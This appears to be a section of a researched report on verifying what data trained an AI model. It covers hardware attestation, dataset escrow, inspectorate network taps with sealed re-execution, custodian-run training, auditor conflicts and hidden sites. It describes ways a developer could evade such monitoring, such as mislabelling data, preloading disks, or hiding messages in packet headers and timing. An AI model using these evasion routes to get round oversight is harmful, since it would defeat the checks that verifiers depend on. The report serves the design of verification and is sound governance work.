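All these systems require the verifier to trust the chip maker to protect its keys and to certify only genuine hardware. Anyone who obtained a valid signing key could forge an attestation for any dataset and any weights, and it would pass every check. PAL\*M requires trust in both Intel and NVIDIA, whose online service checks the graphics processor's report. A regulator or customer might accept that, but a government might not want to rely on keys that a company in a rival country controls.

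The verifier also trusts the firmware, the low-level software that enforces the isolation. An attestation identifies the firmware but can't show that it is free of bugs, so the verifier must track known flaws and reject reports from versions that contain them. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave out side channels, indirect leaks of secrets through effects such as timing, and rely on separate defences against them.

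PAL\*M uses an automated tool to prove that an attacker who controls the host machine can't forge a report or replay an old one. The proof covers the protocol, and it assumes that the hardware works and that the verifier has approved the right program. It can't rule out a mistake in the data loader's code, such as a function that reads a record without hashing it.

The hardest assumption to justify is that nobody has tampered with the machines. Trusted hardware usually protects a cloud customer from the company that owns the servers. Here, the verifier suspects the developer, who may own the servers. In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the attestation of current processors. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to protect against such attacks.

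*AViD Workshop 2026* warns that attestations from inside a data centre are probably not enough on their own if a hostile state controls the building. It suggests adding outside measurements, such as power use, and enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. An enclosure can help only if someone other than the developer controls access to it.

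## Third-party custody of the data, the cluster or the whole run

Guarding an enclosure is a form of custody, in which an outside party, the custodian, controls something the developer would normally control. The custodian might be a regulator, an audit firm, a cloud company or an international inspectorate. It can hold the dataset, watch the cluster or carry out the training. The verifier relies on what the custodian saw and must still take the developer's word for everything else.

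### Holding the dataset

In the simplest arrangement, the developer deposits a copy of the dataset with the custodian before training. The custodian computes the copy's Merkle root, records the date and stores the copy. After the run, the developer reports which data it used, and the custodian compares the report with the copy.

In the running example, the custodian would store OpenWebText, the developer would report OpenWebText, and the two would match. The custodian would not see the 500 batches of private code, which were on the developer's own disks. The custodian can confirm only statement A, that a dataset matching the commitment exists. The verifier must take the developer's word that training on this dataset produced the weights (B), that the starting weights and settings carried no other data (C), and that the model in service has those weights (D).

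A deposit is still better than a bare commitment because the developer can't lose or delete the data before a lawsuit. The custodian can also read the records, so it could look for near-copies or retellings of the novelist's book, which a hash-based proof would miss.

Software companies have long used a similar arrangement called source-code escrow. The company deposits its source code with an agent, who releases it to customers if the company goes bankrupt. Because a deposit can be incomplete or out of date, escrow agents also offer to build the program from the deposited code and compare it with the version the customer uses. The equivalent check for a model would be to retrain it on the deposited data, which costs about as much as the original run.

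*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a much more ambitious custodian, a national public data trust. It would collect data from the web, license them to commercial developers for a share of revenue, and check that those developers trained on nothing else. Developers would still get their own copy of the data, because training would be infeasible if they could read them only through the trust's interface. The trust would therefore need other ways to find out how developers used their copy.

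The trust would plant secret pairs of inputs and responses in its dataset to check that a developer had trained on it. A model trained on the dataset should give the planted response to each planted input, and other models should not. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether any method can do this reliably while keeping the pairs hidden and preserving the model's performance. Even a perfect method would pass a developer that trained on both the trust's data and its own private code.

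To check that the developer used no other data, the trust would test whether the starting weights look random and then replay parts of the training record using Proof-of-Learning. The exclusivity claim would therefore depend on replay, and holding the dataset would mainly make that replay possible. Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing the model's performance with the amount of data the developer requested. A model that performs much better than expected for that amount was probably trained on more, but the comparison would reveal only large additions.

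For statement D, the trust would give a hash of the final weights to the cloud company that hosts the model, which would refuse to run any other weights. If the developer has its own servers, the trust could instead check whether the deployed model responds to secret, unusual inputs as the verified weights do. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the trust can do little if only the developer has the final weights.

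### Watching the cluster

States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check these declarations through measurements, surveillance and verification of facility layouts (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). An AI inspectorate could similarly ask a developer to declare what its cluster is doing, then check whether the declared work accounts for the cluster's activity.

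The most detailed plan for this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper, describes a system for rival states that want to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. It would work as follows:

1. The inspectorate puts network taps on the links between the monitored machines and the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic and send the inspectorate only the hashes.
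2. The developer keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a manifest of which hashes belong to which job.
3. Later, the inspectorate picks some hashes at random, and the developer feeds the matching traffic into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
4. Three small clusters in the room check the traffic against the hashes and re-execute the work. The developer trusts one cluster, the inspectorate trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
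5. If all three agree, the verdict leaves the room over a link that both sides can see.

Each cluster can use fast commercial processors that its owner doesn't fully trust. A small, simple computer gives such a processor the inputs of a computation but not the result the developer claimed, then compares the processor's result with the claimed one. A compromised processor therefore can't just repeat the developer's answer.

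Suppose an inspectorate installed this system around the cluster that trains the GPT-2. OpenWebText and the private code would both enter through the tapped links. The developer could label the code as a software update and hope that the inspectorate never picked those hashes. It could also put the code on the cluster's disks before the taps were in place. Cankaya describes an optional defence against this second method, in which the inspectorate fills the machines' memory and storage with random data, then demands random pieces of it back to confirm that there is no room for anything else. He estimates this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their built-in drives.

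The inspectorate would observe what entered the cluster, but checking statement B would still depend on re-executing a sample of the training steps, which would be as likely to miss a small change as any other replay. It would see the starting weights arrive but would not learn how the developer had made them. It could observe whether statement D holds only if the developer also served the model from a monitored cluster.

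*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a device for the tapped links. It hashes the contents of each packet, rewrites the parts of the header where the developer could hide a message, and changes the timing, which could also carry one. The device is designed for data centres that answer customers' questions. A developer that secretly does other work there has to get the results out, which the device makes difficult.

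This protection is much less useful for training, because the finished weights leave the cluster openly, along with anything the model has learned from private code. Training is also harder to monitor. Cankaya writes that the inspectorate would need either a perimeter as large as the whole training cluster or taps on its internal links, which carry far more traffic.

As with sampled proofs, a failed check might come from a hardware fault instead of cheating. Cankaya says the two sides should agree in advance on how to investigate, with the developer disclosing more at each stage.

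A large data centre usually does other work besides the declared training run, and a developer could hide more training in that work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that all this work consists of the same basic arithmetic, which makes large training runs hard to distinguish from other work at the chip level. Inspectors would have to show that a large share of the chips' time went to something harmless. One option is to limit the speed of the links between groups of chips, so that the groups can't work together on one large training run.

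*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes a way to do this without revealing the work. Someone can reproduce each answer from a finished model separately, because it depends on fixed weights and a fairly small input, whereas a late step in a large training run depends on everything the model has learned so far. The proposed tests rely on this difference. According to the paper, a data centre couldn't pass them while training a leading model, even with algorithms designed to cheat. That could help rule out a second large run at the same site, but the method isn't aimed at anything as small as 500 extra batches for a GPT-2.

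None of this is ready for an inspectorate to use on a large training run. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists the assurance of training as a direction for future research. It expresses more confidence about proving which model is running, and such a proof would support statement D. For now, inspectors would have to visit in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

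### Carrying out the training

A custodian that runs the training itself can vouch for most of the exclusivity claim. One way to organise this would be:

1. The developer sends the custodian the dataset, the training program and the settings.
2. The custodian checks the dataset against the published commitment and reads the program to make sure that it contains no hidden data.
3. The custodian generates the starting weights from a public seed.
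4. It trains the model on machines that the developer can't reach.
5. It gives the developer the weights and signs a statement containing the hashes of the dataset, the program, the settings and the weights.

The GPT-2 developer could no longer pause after step 9,000 to add its private code, because the developer would have no access to the cluster. The custodian sees directly whether statements A and B are true and can check most of statement C. It doesn't have to sample steps or allow for rounding errors, since it ran every step itself.

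The verifier still has to trust the developer about where the records came from, including whether a model trained on the novelist's book wrote some of them. The developer could also fine-tune the model after receiving it. To support statement D, the custodian could keep the weights and serve the model itself, or someone could regularly compare the deployed weights with the signed hash.

Engineers often intervene in long training runs, for example to restart after a hardware failure or lower the learning rate when training becomes unstable. The developer would have to request each change, and the custodian would have to record it and decide whether it could introduce undeclared data. This would be slow, and the custodian would learn a lot about how the developer trains its models.

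There is no well-known case of a neutral organisation pretraining a large language model for someone else and certifying the data. Commercial fine-tuning comes close. When Gisler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano for their dolphin experiment, they supplied the data, and OpenAI ran the training and kept the weights, so OpenAI could confirm which file was used. But OpenAI also supplied the starting weights and hasn't published the data they were trained on, so the arrangement wouldn't support statement C.

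Health researchers already use a form of custody for ordinary statistics. OpenSAFELY, a system for studying patient records in England, lets researchers write their code using made-up data. The system runs the code on the real records inside a secure environment, publishes a log of the jobs, and releases results only after staff have checked them. A custodian can therefore run other people's code on confidential data and keep a public record of what it ran. However, the results staff check are mostly small tables, and they could not check half a gigabyte of model weights by reading them, because nobody can see what a model has learned that way.

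In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a recent demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. They showed that several organisations could inspect code together and then run it on their private data without revealing the data to one another. Harack argues that governments and companies could already use this approach at scale to examine AI systems. Training a model under the same conditions would be a much larger undertaking.

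Cloud companies are the obvious candidates to run the training, since they already own the machines many developers use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that regulators might want them to confirm whether a customer used a particular training dataset. However, a cloud company normally doesn't look at what customers do on the machines it rents out. It could measure how much computing a customer used, but it would need the customer's cooperation and something like trusted hardware to identify the dataset.

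### Who pays the custodian

Few organisations can train a large model competently, and most of them develop their own models or sell computing to companies that do. A developer won't want to hand its data to a competitor. A cloud company acting as custodian would have to report on one of its largest customers, which it may also have invested in. A regulator or university would be more independent but would probably have to hire the expertise. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that outside evaluators already struggle with limited resources and can see little of how companies develop their models.

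Safety auditors have a similar conflict of interest. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported in December 2026 that AI companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, calls for rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Both writers have a commercial interest in the answer, and Desai discloses that her firm sells the kind of service she writes about, but the problem they describe is real and would apply equally to a custodian of training data.

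Financial auditors have long worked under this arrangement, and Wirecard shows how it can fail. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. An outside trustee was supposedly managing the money at two banks in the Philippines. The audit firm EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for years. The *Financial Times* reported that month that EY had gone more than three years without asking a bank in Singapore to confirm an earlier balance of up to €1 billion. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

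Wirecard had an auditor and a custodian, but the auditor accepted paperwork without checking it at the source. A custodian of a training run would make the same mistake if it compared the dataset with logs that the developer had sent it. The custodian should instead compute the hashes from the data that the machines read and send its signed statement directly to the verifier.

Training data are harder to audit than money in one respect. An auditor can check a company's reported cash balance against its bank's records, but if a developer trains on its own private code using its own machines, nobody else has a record of which data it used. The power company and the chip supplier may have records of how much computing took place, but not of the data.

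A public data trust would not depend on developers' fees, but it could face other pressures. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might lobby the government or corrupt the trust's board members. A government could also use its control of the budget to push the trust into approving data for an intelligence agency's model. They suggest giving the trust independence like a central bank's and funding it partly from developers' royalties. However, relying on royalties would give the trust a reason to keep large developers happy.

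The custodian also has to keep what it holds secure, because a facility with several developers' datasets and weights would be an attractive target for spies. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the US research organisation RAND, proposes purpose-built facilities that protect models from hostile states with strict internal barriers and one-way data links. RAND says proven technology is enough to build them, but the design is for running finished models. For training, a possible starting point is a recommendation from IFP, a US think tank, that a consortium of government and industry coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

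### Sites that the custodian doesn't see

A custodian can watch only the places it knows about. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared sites as a separate problem from checking declared work, because even perfect records from one data centre can't show what happened at another. Cankaya and colleagues also exclude undeclared computing from the scope of their design.

Hidden sites matter less for the exclusivity claim than for an arms-control agreement. An agreement might ban a kind of training everywhere, so training of that kind at a single secret data centre would break it. The exclusivity claim concerns one set of weights. If a custodian generates the starting weights, runs the training and confirms which weights are in service, another site can't change those weights. A hidden site could still affect the model through the dataset. A developer could train a second model there on private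 code and have it write some of the records the custodian later receives.

A hidden site is a more serious problem if the custodian only watches the declared cluster, because the developer could use the site to prepare the starting weights or to fine-tune the finished GPT-2. To prevent this, an inspectorate has to control which weights enter and leave the declared cluster, or find the hidden site.

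Training clusters may get harder to find. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) warns that developers may be able to train leading models on computers spread over many locations, and so avoid rules that apply only to large data centres. If a developer declares all its locations, inspectors might be able to follow the traffic between them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Cankaya's paper suggested requiring the hashes of data leaving one monitored site to match the hashes of data entering another.

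Inspectors can also learn about a run from the people who worked on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Any of them might report a secret run, or contradict a colleague in an interview. But a developer could limit the secret to a small, loyal group, and adding 500 batches of private code might take only one engineer. Baker and colleagues also expect the number of people needed to fall as AI takes over more of the work.

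### What custody costs

Published figures are scarce, and most of them are targets or rough estimates.

| Item | What is known about the cost |
|---|---|
| Adding taps and sealed re-execution to an existing cluster | Cankaya expects that it must cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the monitored hardware |
| Developing a demonstration gateway | Cankaya and colleagues expect about the cost of a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts |
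| Running a public data trust | Chan and colleagues expect verification and data collection to be extremely expensive but give no figure |
| Employing inspectors | No known figure for a training run |
| Having a custodian carry out the training | No known figure for the fee or the delay |

Sealed re-execution needs duplicate hardware. If three clusters each repeat 1 percent of a $10 million training run, the computing costs at least $300,000, and more if the clusters are less efficient than the original. That doesn't include guards or the storage the developer needs for its recorded traffic. Cankaya thinks the sealed room could be as small as three server racks.

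Closely monitoring every chip would require far more equipment. According to Baker and colleagues, it might take one device per chip, or millions in total. Inspectors could use one per rack if they accepted larger errors, but checking the exclusivity claim requires high accuracy.

A custodian that carries out the run doesn't have to repeat any training, so this approach could require almost no extra computation. The main drawbacks for the developer are delay and loss of confidentiality, since the custodian sees its data, program and settings. Even a cheap service might therefore attract few developers that consider their training methods valuable.

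### Dividing custody among parties that distrust each other

Under third-party custody, the verifier has to trust the custodian instead of the developer, and the custodian may be dishonest, careless or under the developer's influence. Several proposals address this by giving parties with opposing interests control over different parts of the system.

Baker and colleagues describe a cluster that a developer and an inspectorate could secure together without trusting each other. The inspectorate supplies, guards and operates the machines, so it can rely on their results. The developer supervises their use and controls what leaves the room, so it can stop the inspectorate from stealing its data.

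Cankaya applies the same idea to individual devices. Optical splitters copy everything that the inspectorate's taps send out, so the developer can confirm that only the correct hashes leave the building. A simple splitter is made of strands of glass fused together, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. They can't usefully inspect a modern processor this way, because even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal a deliberately hidden flaw.

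The three clusters in the sealed room protect against a false verdict because all of them have to agree. With invented figures, suppose that each cluster has a 5 percent chance of passing a false training run. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three pass it is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 in 8,000

Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that all three clusters share a software bug that the developer can exploit. The total risk rises to about 1 percent, and a fourth or fifth cluster with the same bug would hardly reduce it. The parties therefore need different hardware and software, and preferably different sources of funding. Requiring agreement also lets any one party block a result, and a malicious cluster could leak one bit of information each time it deliberately disagreed. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance on a limit for such failures.

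Giving each party a different job increases the risk of fraud. Suppose one company stores the dataset, another trains the model and a third checks the deployed weights. Each sees less of the developer's confidential material than a single custodian would, but a dishonest company at any stage could make the whole claim false, and the other two might never notice. Having several parties do the same job makes fraud harder but gives more people access to the data and the weights.

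For an ordinary commercial model, the verifier could have two parties with opposing interests share the most sensitive job. An authors' association and the developer might each appoint an observer to the training run, and both observers would have to sign the final statement. The developer's observer would watch for leaks, and the association's for undeclared books. The association's observer would need enough technical skill to recognise a problem, and someone other than the developer would have to pay them.
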